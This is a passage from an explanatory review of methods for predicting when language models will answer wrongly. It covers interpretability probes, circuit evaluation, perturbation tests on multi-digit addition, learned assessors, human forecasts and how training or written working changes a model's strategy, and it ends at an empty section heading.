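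These results come from test sets in which half of the answers were wrong, but errors are usually rarer. For example, the model still got 91% of the price questions right with the new currency sign. At an AUC-ROC of 0.86, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers while also flagging about 25% of right ones. Out of 100 answers to those questions, it would flag about 7 of the 9 wrong ones and 23 of the 91 right ones. A user could check the flagged answers, but most of them would be right.

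### Does consistent success imply one mechanism?

Counterfactual simulation assumes that a model which consistently gets a task right has a systematic solution, and that the model is likely to be wrong when it stops using that solution. A patchwork of heuristics can violate both assumptions.

A model might handle price ranges with one set of rules for items under $5, another for items from $5 to $10, and so on, each adding directly to the logit of "yes" or "no". No single part of its activity would then represent "above the lower bound", but the search might still find a part that works for many familiar questions. If a new question relied on other rules, the swaps would fail, and the method would predict an error even if those rules gave the right answer.

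An evaluator can also miss failures by checking only whether the usual components are present. This check would have missed Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors, which did not come from a lack of matching heuristic neurons.

However, the method can work even if the model doesn't follow an algorithm throughout. Many narrow rules could together produce one signal for "above the lower bound", which later layers use for every question. Swapping that signal would work regardless of how the model computed it. The method depends on the model using the same signal across different questions, and the researchers can measure this on familiar questions by counting how often a swap has the predicted effect. Huang and colleagues found that a higher success rate for swaps generally went with better predictions of correctness, until the swaps were almost perfect and further improvements made no difference.

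The paper's price task shows how a mechanism can be incomplete. When the lower-bound check failed, the model seemed to answer no without using the upper-bound check. This shortcut is sound, but with it, a failed swap of the upper-bound check would not always indicate an error.

### An input designed to mislead

Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model tracks the length of a line of text. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team used the model's attention patterns to hypothesize a specific way the counting could fail, then confirmed it by constructing a "visual illusion", an input that misleads the model.

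This prediction is close to what Li and colleagues mean by an engineering tolerance, since it identifies both an input and the mistake it should cause. The attacks on KataGo, by contrast, did not require understanding how its network worked. The illusion shows that the evaluator correctly understood something about the counting mechanism, but not how often ordinary text causes the same mistake, or whether the model has other weaknesses that an evaluator would not expect from its attention patterns.

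### Circuits that leave out the errors

Forecasts from a mechanism depend on the quality of the circuit researchers have found. They usually test a circuit by measuring how well it reproduces the network's behaviour by itself. If the network is nearly always right, the network's errors hardly affect the result.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one of the best-studied circuits, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "Katie and Vanessa were at the office, and Vanessa gave a bone to". The right answer is Katie, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability on 884 of 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore match the model on 99.1% of sentences while reproducing none of its errors.

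The real circuits came close to this. With the rest of the network set to its average activity, one circuit found by hand and three found automatically matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one automatic search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

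To find out what was missing, they added attention heads back to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On new sentences, an extension with heads at 63 additional positions reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random extensions of similar structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

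Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given. When the researchers replaced the added heads' information about the object with information from the word "snack", the extended circuit chose the right name in 107 of 137 cases. Whether someone gives a bone or a snack should make no difference to who receives it. An evaluator with only the original circuit would have had no reason to vary the object when looking for failures.

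Circuits don't always reproduce a model's errors less often than its right answers. One automatically found circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced 69% of errors and 66% of right answers, so it was mediocre at both. Some of the gap arises because models often make errors by a narrow margin, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the gap shrank in several science-question tests but persisted in every circuit for the name task.

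Researchers who rely on the standard scores can also choose the wrong circuit. Automatic searches produce many candidates. To score each one, researchers replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, then measure how close the output probabilities are to the full model's. They often choose the circuit with the closest match. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts.

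In those pairs, the circuit with the better score was only one to two percentage points worse on average, and each test used only 100 prompts, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. But when the researchers set activity outside the circuit to zero, the worse circuit got the better score in 38% to 44% of pairs. They attribute much of the problem to replacing that activity, which gives the circuit's components inputs they would not normally get. Restoring some of the original inputs corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

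### Moving to another model

Using a circuit found in one model to predict failures in another would save evaluators a lot of work. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when such a transfer is justified. Even two models with the same architecture and training data can use different attention heads for the same function, because the architecture doesn't determine which head in a layer performs it.

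Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, using nine versions of each size with different random starting values. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied more, especially between sizes. An evaluator could therefore reasonably expect a new model of this family to have such a head, but would have to find its position. The study covers one very simple kind of head, measures only where it attends, and doesn't test whether whole circuits carry over or whether models with similar heads fail on the same inputs.

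Circuits are also harder to find in practical settings. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that operates live websites by choosing from a list of possible actions. In about a third of its steps, the model output an action not on the list, such as typing into a search box the page did not have.

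A probe on the model's activity at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUC-ROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Shifting the activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When Aghzal and colleagues instead targeted particular attention heads and groups of neurons, they corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. The computation seems to be spread across many components, and the part of the prompt that matters varies from one step to the next.

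As with the bracket models, the researchers could predict the failure without explaining it. The direction lost much of its corrective effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Without knowing what the direction represents, an evaluator can't tell in advance which changes will weaken that effect.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what an evaluator has to know and collect before using them.

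| Method | Knowledge of the mechanism | Examples of failure | Trained models | Cost for each new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns across models | The rules a model might have learned | Results from other models on unfamiliar inputs | Dozens to hundreds | None, as the forecast covers a class of inputs |
| Counterfactual simulation | The steps, and where the model stores them | None | One | Many runs of the model |
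| Value probing | The steps, and where the model stores them | None | One | About half the cost of an answer |
| Ordinary probe | None | Many right and wrong answers | One | Half to all of the cost of an answer |
| Confidence score | None | None | One | One answer |
| Input designed to mislead | A detailed account of the mechanism | None | One | One answer, to test the input |

Training many models to calibrate a forecast is practical only when the models are tiny. The largest of Li and colleagues' bracket models had about 250,000 parameters, and training them all took about 25 hours on a single high-end chip. Nobody could train hundreds of versions of a leading language model for this purpose. Computing requirements also limit counterfactual simulation, and Huang and colleagues did not run it on the 70-billion-parameter model they used to test confidence scores.

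An ordinary probe suits an evaluator who has plenty of wrong answers but no account of the mechanism, though it may stop working when the questions change. Counterfactual simulation is more attractive when wrong answers are rare and researchers have already studied the task. Neither method helps much when a model nearly always succeeds at a task and no one has explained how, which is the case for many skills of the leading models.

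### The AIMO interpretability challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests such methods on much harder problems. Teams predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still solve it after a specified kind of change, such as renaming variables, adding irrelevant information or introducing typing errors. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it fails on most of the changed versions.

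Mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that calculates the answer from its inputs. For instance, one geometry problem gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides, and its program can solve the problem for other lengths. The organisers can therefore produce as many new versions as they need and still know the right answers. In their early trials, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another reduced Gemini-3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They chose these examples to show that such changes can cause failures, so the figures don't measure how often this happens.

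The organisers offer two simple methods as starting points, and the proposal reports results for both on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's internal activity was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the model's confidence while it worked through the problem reached 69%. The probe's results varied by about 8 percentage points and the classifier's by about 10, so the probe's lead over guessing is uncertain.

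The organisers planned a hidden test of about 240 problem-model pairs. Even if all 240 were independent, chance could move a method's score by about six percentage points in either direction, so small differences between the top entries will mean little. The organisers plan to present the final results at a workshop on 11 December 2026, according to the competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

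The rules allow teams to use any signal, including statistics that require no access to the model's internals, so a winning entry would not necessarily show that understanding a model's mechanism helps predict its failures.

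## Predicting failure from test results alone

Most people who evaluate a leading model work outside the company that built it and can't see its internal activity. They can only ask it questions and check the answers. They can still learn something about the model's strategy by choosing questions well, and they can use a large record of right and wrong answers to forecast failures statistically, even if nobody knows how the model works.

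### Changing the problem but not the task

Perturbation tests resemble the rule assessments that psychologists use with children. The evaluator changes a detail that would not affect a general procedure, such as the order of the two numbers in a sum, and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested language models on adding numbers of up to twenty digits. They reasoned that a model that follows the rules of addition should do equally well when other symbols replace the digits. It should also get B + A right whenever it gets A + B right, and it should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer.

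For the first test, they replaced the digits with letters. In one version, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 147 + 255 becomes dhy + avv, and the answer is hua. The prompt contained an addition table for the letters, instructions for column addition and two solved examples.

| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
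| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying rules. Failure on letters alone doesn't establish this, because a model could have a sound procedure for adding digits but be unable to apply it to letters. The prompts also differed, since the ordinary sums came without instructions. When the researchers added instructions for column addition to the ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B handled carries correctly about 29 percentage points less often. The longer prompt may therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy on letters, but probably not most of it, since that model's overall accuracy fell from 83% on ordinary sums to less than 1% on letters.

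In a more informative follow-up test, the researchers kept the digits but changed their meanings, so that 1 might stand for zero. On numbers of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 85% of ordinary sums right, 55% of sums written in letters and 1.3% of sums with reassigned digits. If unfamiliar notation were the only difficulty, reassigned digits should be no harder than letters. The ordinary sums that the model has learned seem to interfere with the reassigned ones.

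For the second test, Yan and colleagues gave models 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders and sampled ten answers to each sum. For about 10% of the pairs, Llama 3.3 70B got one order right and the other wrong in at least half of the tries. A model that adds column by column and makes random errors would sometimes show this pattern too. But for 1,771 pairs (3.5%), Llama got one order right all ten times and the other wrong all ten times. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, we would expect practically no such pairs, so Llama's method must depend on the order. Qwen2.5-72B had only 25 such pairs.

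Swapping the numbers is also an easy way to catch errors, because if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. However, the evaluator has to run the model first, so this method doesn't predict errors in advance.

### What the length of a sum reveals

In the third test, many models' accuracy fell on numbers of four to six digits, then rose on numbers of eight to ten digits. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a patchwork of heuristics for particular lengths.

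Bie and colleagues found a different reason why longer sums can be easier. They asked seven models to add random numbers of up to 100 digits, and GPT-5 did best when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so a 63-digit number divides evenly while a 62-digit number leaves a final group of two. Models that appear to read one digit at a time did not show this cycle. Accuracy can therefore rise with length because of how a model splits its input, even if it uses the same procedure at every length.

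Bie and colleagues also used the wrong answers to diagnose the errors, much as Debuggy did with children's subtractions. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. They counted an error as a shift if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum, which has about a 0.002% chance of happening by accident. They counted it as a carry error if the first wrong digit was off by one in the expected direction and the digits in the column to its right added up to 9 or 10.

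These two types accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while the other two mostly shifted a number. Without looking inside either model, an evaluator could therefore predict that Claude Opus 4.1 will have particular trouble with sums in which many columns add to 9 or 10, and that GPT-5 will do worse on 62-digit numbers than on 63-digit ones.

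Such a forecast extends to new lengths only if the model keeps using the same strategy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula to accuracy at different lengths and reports that it worked for Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, possibly because Pro uses different algorithms at different lengths. The formula worked for all three models when the prompt made them split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps.

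### Changing a word problem

Putting a sum into a story doesn't always make it harder. When Yan et al. did this with eight-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 84% to 95%. De Leeuw et al. designed a more demanding version that keeps the sum the same but makes the surrounding context increasingly distracting.

Another kind of test changes a detail that does affect the answer. Suppose a model has seen many problems like "A library with 147 maps buys 255 more. How many does it have now?" An evaluator could change this to "A library with 147 maps decides not to buy 255 more." The answer is now 147, but a model that repeats the familiar solution will answer 402.

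Yan et al. (2025), a different group from the one that tested addition, built a set of such problems called RoR-Bench. They found that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem could cut the performance of top models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%. An evaluator who tested only changes that leave the answer the same would miss this failure, because a model can easily pass those tests by reciting a memorized solution.

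### How to train an assessor

Perturbation tests need an evaluator to guess which changes might matter. An assessor can instead learn from past results which questions a model tends to get wrong. A basic assessor takes four steps to build and use:

1. Give the model many questions with known answers and record which ones it gets right.
2. Convert the text of each question into a row of numbers, such as counts of short word sequences or an embedding, which is a numerical summary produced by another network.
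3. Fit a classifier that estimates the probability of a right answer from those numbers.
4. Convert a new question in the same way and calculate its probability before the model sees it.

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) notes that an assessor can also learn from several models at once if its input includes a description of each model, such as its size. External auditors can build an assessor, since they need only the questions and the results.

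In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for assessors from the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They trained twelve assessors for each model, pairing each of four ways of representing the text with each of three kinds of classifier. None used the model's answers to new questions or its internal activity.

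The benchmark scores each model and assessor together. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless, so a good score requires both accuracy and predictability. The main measure is the share of questions that a user can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. Suppose an assessor ranks ten sums from most to least likely to succeed, and the model gets the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth wrong. A user who tolerates 20% errors can accept the first seven, which include one error, while a user who tolerates 10% can accept only the first four.

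Even on new questions from the same test, most assessors did about as well as guessing, and only a few reached an AUC-ROC near 0.7. Some pairs scored well at an error limit of 20%, partly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At a limit of 10% or lower, the share of acceptable questions fell sharply.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then tried the assessors on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that none of the assessors had trained on. The best pairs accepted fewer questions than before, and they were not the pairs that had done best on MMLU-Pro. So an assessor chosen for its results on familiar questions could easily be a poor one for unfamiliar questions.

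### Rating what a question demands

One explanation for these results is that an assessor trained on text learns facts about wording that don't carry over to other tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the text with ratings of what each question requires. (This is Lexin Zhou, not the Zhou of the RASP study.)

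They first wrote 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

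The second step is to build the model's ability profile. For each scale, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is higher, then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. A standard curve for this is

Pr(right answer at level d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where *k* sets how steeply success falls and *a* is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, the ability for natural science was 4.3. If *k* were 1, the model would get about 79% of questions right at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

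Unlike an average score, the ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the selected science questions right. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability score would remain 4.3.

The third step is to predict success by comparing abilities with demands. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4. For more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 models on the 18 ratings and the guessing measure. They compared these assessors with two kinds of text-based assessor. The table gives the average AUC-ROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

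| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from the assessor's training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from the assessor's training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks, but they stayed more accurate on new ones, where the assessor that used word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. With demand ratings, the predicted probabilities on new benchmarks differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, so they can also help forecast average accuracy.

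Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the AUC-ROC was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough to reveal the limits of the strongest models. These figures come from the 2025 version of the study, which *Nature* published in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

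The scales describe what makes a question hard in general, which may differ from what makes it hard for a particular model. Someone rating 147 + 255 and 147 + 293 would presumably give them the same values on every scale, so the assessor would predict the same chance of success for both. A model that uses the one-column rule gets the second sum right every time but the first only half the time. To tell the two sums apart, the assessor would need another input, such as the number of columns whose digits add to nine, and the evaluator would add this only after suspecting the rule.

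### How surprising the model finds the prompt

Language models assign probabilities to the text they read as well as to the text they write. An evaluator who can obtain these probabilities can look for signs that a prompt is unusual for the model. The standard measure is surprisal:

surprisal of a token = −log₂ Pr(token | all earlier tokens).

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10.

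In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) trained a classifier to predict when models would confuse literal and figurative language. The classifier used surprisal and related measures, such as how uncertain the model was about each next word. An idiom such as "spill the beans" usually becomes more predictable once it has begun, so an unexpected rise in surprisal may mean that the model has not recognized it.

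They tested it on five datasets and scored the forecasts by F1, which is 0 for a detector that catches no errors and 1 for one that catches every error without false alarms. Simpler signals, such as the average probability of the words in the sentence, often scored 0 for the larger models on the hardest datasets. The combined measures did better on every dataset and for every model family, and the gains were clearest for models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

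All five datasets concern figurative language, so these results may not apply to arithmetic. If the digits of a sum are random, surprisal should be about the same for 147 + 255 as for 147 + 293. Surprisal might flag dhy + avv as unfamiliar, but it would probably not identify a difficult carry. The method also needs the probability of every token in the prompt, which some companies don't provide.

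### Human forecasts

People forecast a model's success whenever they decide whether to trust it with a task. Nicholas Carlini's *A GPT-4 capability forecasting challenge* (2024) asked people to predict which questions GPT-4 could answer. According to a review by Pacchiardi and colleagues, participants did only slightly better than random guessing. The review also cites a 2024 study in which Vafa and others found that people overestimate a model's future performance after interacting with it, especially if the model is large and the stakes are high.

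More capable models have not made failures easier for people to predict. Lexin Zhou and others found in 2024 that human predictions become unreliable as systems improve. Bansal and others reported the same year that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of an AI agent that writes software. Steyvers and others found in 2025 that people also couldn't reliably tell from a model's explanation whether its statement was correct. These studies predate the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know whether people predict those models any better.

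One reason for these mistakes is that human skills tend to come in a fixed order. A person who can prove new theorems can almost certainly add two long numbers, because children learn arithmetic first and advanced mathematics builds on it. Bie and colleagues point out that this order doesn't hold for language models, which won medals in international mathematics competitions while still often making mistakes in long addition. For GPT-5, a 63-digit sum is also easier than a 62-digit one, although most people would expect it to be slightly harder.

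People also tend to assume that someone who can explain a concept can use it. Teachers rely on this when they ask a few "keystone" questions, which someone who doesn't understand the concept would be unlikely to answer correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that models can answer such questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

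A pupil who clearly explains when to carry a 1 can probably add 147 and 255, and any mistakes will probably be slips. The same explanation from a model is weaker evidence that it can add. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying correctly even though its internal activity showed a different method. When Yan and colleagues asked models to explain addition before doing it, accuracy generally stayed about the same. An exam designed for people may therefore work badly for a model even if every question is sound, because its few questions are meant to represent many others that the model might get wrong.

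### Averages, classes and single inputs

Few of these methods support all three types of failure forecast.

| Method | Average accuracy | A class of inputs | A single input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation tests | Only for the kind of change tested | Yes, such as sums written in letters | No |
| Sorting errors by type | Yes, if the strategy stays the same | Yes, such as sums with many near-carries | A probability at best |
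| Text-based assessors | Good only on familiar tasks | Only if the text reveals the class | Weak, especially on new benchmarks |
| Demand ratings | Fairly good on new benchmarks | Yes, by type and level of demand | Moderate on new benchmarks |
| Surprisal | Not tested | Not tested | Useful for figurative language |
| Human judgement | Often too optimistic | Often misled by human skills | Barely better than guessing for GPT-4 |

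An AUC-ROC of 0.75 is high enough to help decide which answers to check first, but not high enough to guarantee that an unchecked answer is right. Perturbation tests are often more useful to someone who works with one class of inputs. For example, a company that uses letter codes for numbers would learn more from the letter test than from a general assessor.

### When the test contains the same shortcut

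Assessors also learn from past results, so a change that makes a model fail can make its assessor fail too. Suppose a model uses the one-column rule, and its assessor has trained only on sums in which no column adds to nine. Both have a perfect record. On 147 + 353, whose tens column adds to nine, the model has to guess, but the assessor still predicts success because nothing in its training distinguished this sum from the others.

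*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) examines whether testing on a new dataset exposes such problems. The models in the study answer a question by selecting a phrase from a passage. They had been trained on a dataset called SQuAD, and some had learned shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase that appears near words from the question.

To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut directly, the researchers divided SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. They ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts and by their scores on other datasets. If scores on new data reveal reliance on shortcuts, the two rankings should match. The table gives their Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

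| Dataset used to rank the models | Correlation with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.8 |
| AdversarialQA | Nearly 0.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (the familiar dataset) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the two rankings agree on how to order about 85% of pairs of models, while 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, barely better than chance. Two of the five new datasets were therefore much worse at revealing shortcuts than the familiar one. Even a fairly high correlation could be misleading at the top of the ranking. The model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best alternative.

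SQuAD, TriviaQA and SearchQA share shortcuts. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost about 15% of their accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts stopped working, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that works on both the old and new datasets can raise a model's scores on both. The study covers only known shortcuts in one kind of task, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

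The general-scales results have a related limitation. Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks from the assessor, but the language models may have seen similar questions in training. An AUC-ROC of 0.75 therefore measures how well the assessor predicts failures on questions that are new to the assessor, not on questions that are new to the model.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing test questions for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the one-column rule, the evaluator would include many sums whose tens digits add to nine, both with and without a carry from the units, and give the assessor the column totals as inputs. The assessor could then learn to predict errors on 147 + 353 even if the test didn't include that sum.

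## When step-by-step reasoning or further training changes the strategy

A forecast based on a model's strategy holds only while the model uses that strategy. If a model looks only one column ahead when adding, an evaluator might correctly predict that it will get half of sums like 147 + 255 wrong. If the developer then trains the model to write out its carries, the forecast is out of date, even for the same sums.

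### Replacing a strategy during training

Children keep several strategies for years and gradually change how often they use each one. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, the arithmetic heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The clearest evidence of one strategy replacing another comes from a much smaller network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two labeled characters, then a new drawing of one of them for the network to label. Each character keeps the same label throughout training.

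Suppose character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. The network can find the character in the prompt that resembles the new drawing and copy its label (a form of in-context learning), or it can recall from training that X is 24 and pick that label from the two in the prompt. Both strategies work on the training data, so Singh and colleagues tested the network on prompts where the two strategies give different answers. If the prompt labels X as 25 and Y as 24, a network that copies will label a new drawing of X as 25, while one that recalls will label it as 24.

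Early in training, the network mostly copied. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, and by the end the network almost always recalled. Predictions based on an early test would have been wrong for nearly every swapped prompt by the end of training.

The strategies competed but also shared components. Attention heads in the second layer copied a label from the prompt under both strategies, while the first layer determined which label. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The shared heads also helped the copying strategy develop. A new network learned very slowly on data that required the copying strategy, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a fully trained network that relied on recall. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition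 "strategy coopetition".

They summarize it in a small mathematical model. Copying needs three components, *a*, *b* and *c*, while recall needs *d*, *b* and *c*. Training reduces the total

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²,

where E₁ is the error of copying, E₂ is the error of recall, and the last term penalizes the network for having both *a* and *d*. The constant μ is a handicap on copying. Copying develops first because *a* is smaller than *d* and so quicker to learn. But even when copying is perfect (E₁ = 0), the first term is still μE₂, so the network can improve by learning to recall. If μ is zero, that pressure disappears and copying should last.

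Singh and colleagues tested this prediction by making the new drawing identical to one in the prompt, which makes copying easier. The copying strategy then persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, although the usual shift to recall is so slow at that size that they never saw it finish.

The second-layer heads kept performing nearly the same function while the network's answers to the swapped prompts reversed, so finding the same components at two stages of training isn't enough to establish that the strategy is the same. These are small networks on an artificial task, so the result doesn't show that language models replace their arithmetic strategies.

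### Writing down the carries

A model can also change its strategy without further training if it starts writing out its working. To add 68,357 and 31,645 and write only the answer, 100,002, a model has to predict a carry that starts in the units and passes through every column. If the first number were 68,354, there would be no carry and the answer would be 99,999.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a procedure that works through a sum column by column will run out of layers if the sum is long enough. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because the model runs again for each token, and its attention heads can read the earlier results from the text.

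| What the model writes | What it needs for this step |
|---|---|
| 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1 | Two digits from the question |
| 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | Two digits and the carry from the line above |
| 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | The same |
| 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | The same |
| 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | The same |
| 100,002 | The last carry and the written digits, in reverse order |

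Under the one-column rule, the model has a 50% chance of getting the first digit right. If it instead writes these six lines, with a 1% chance of a slip on each, it has a 94% chance of getting the whole answer right (0.99⁶). Columns that add to nine are no longer especially hard, but the model can now read the wrong digit from the question, miscopy the answer or fail to finish.

### What post-training adds

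A model's written steps may not be the steps it uses, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied whether written steps matter in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers published copies from three stages of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The imitation copy was trained on example answers. The preference copy was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the reward copy then went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

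Dalton wrote 128 sums at each of three lengths (two, four and six digits). Some had no carries, some had a carry through every column, and some looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not. Each copy solved every sum twice, once giving only the answer and once showing step-by-step working. Only the reward copy was significantly more accurate with working, by 6.2 percentage points, but its gain was not significantly larger than the imitation copy's.

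That comparison leaves out sums where the model failed to finish either answer within 2,048 tokens. It covers 383 sums for the imitation copy but only 291 for the reward copy, which sometimes kept writing without making progress, especially on six-digit sums. If unfinished answers were counted as wrong, there might be no gain.

Dalton then gave each copy's working to the other copies and asked them for the final answer. All three did about equally well when given the same working, and all did best with working from the reward copy. This suggests that post-training improved the working a model writes more than its ability to use it. However, the receiving copies may have found the answer in the text without following the steps.

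Dalton also looked for the carries inside the model. Probes could read them about equally well in the imitation and reward copies, but Dalton could not reliably control them. In one experiment, Dalton swapped part of the model's activity between pairs of sums to change a single carry. The swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of the 64 pairs for the imitation copy and 12.5% for the reward copy. A simpler method of replacing activity never produced the predicted answer. The model may spread its carries across many components, or Dalton may have changed the wrong parts.

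To test the written carries, Dalton prevented the model from attending to particular lines of its working and measured how much its later predictions changed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) ÷ P′(x)],

where P(x) is the normal probability of token *x* and P′(x) is its probability with the line blocked. If blocking a line changes the probabilities of the digits 4 and 3 from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, D is about 0.37. Lines that used a carry had a larger effect in the preference and reward copies than in the imitation copy.

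The reward copy could usually work without any one of these lines. When it wrote new steps with a carry line blocked, the digit in that column changed about as often as when a random line was blocked. But when Dalton also blocked the line before it, where the model had worked out the carry, the digit changed significantly more often than when a random pair of lines was blocked. In the example above, the model could recover the carry for "3 + 6 + 1" from the previous line, "5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1". Blocking both lines also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

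A model can depend on its written working without being accurate. The preference copy was about as sensitive to carry lines as the reward copy, but its accuracy did not improve as much, perhaps because written working preserves mistakes as well as correct results. The pattern was also weaker for subtraction. Each stage of training used different data, so the experiments can't show whether the rewards themselves caused the difference.

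### Carries in frontier models

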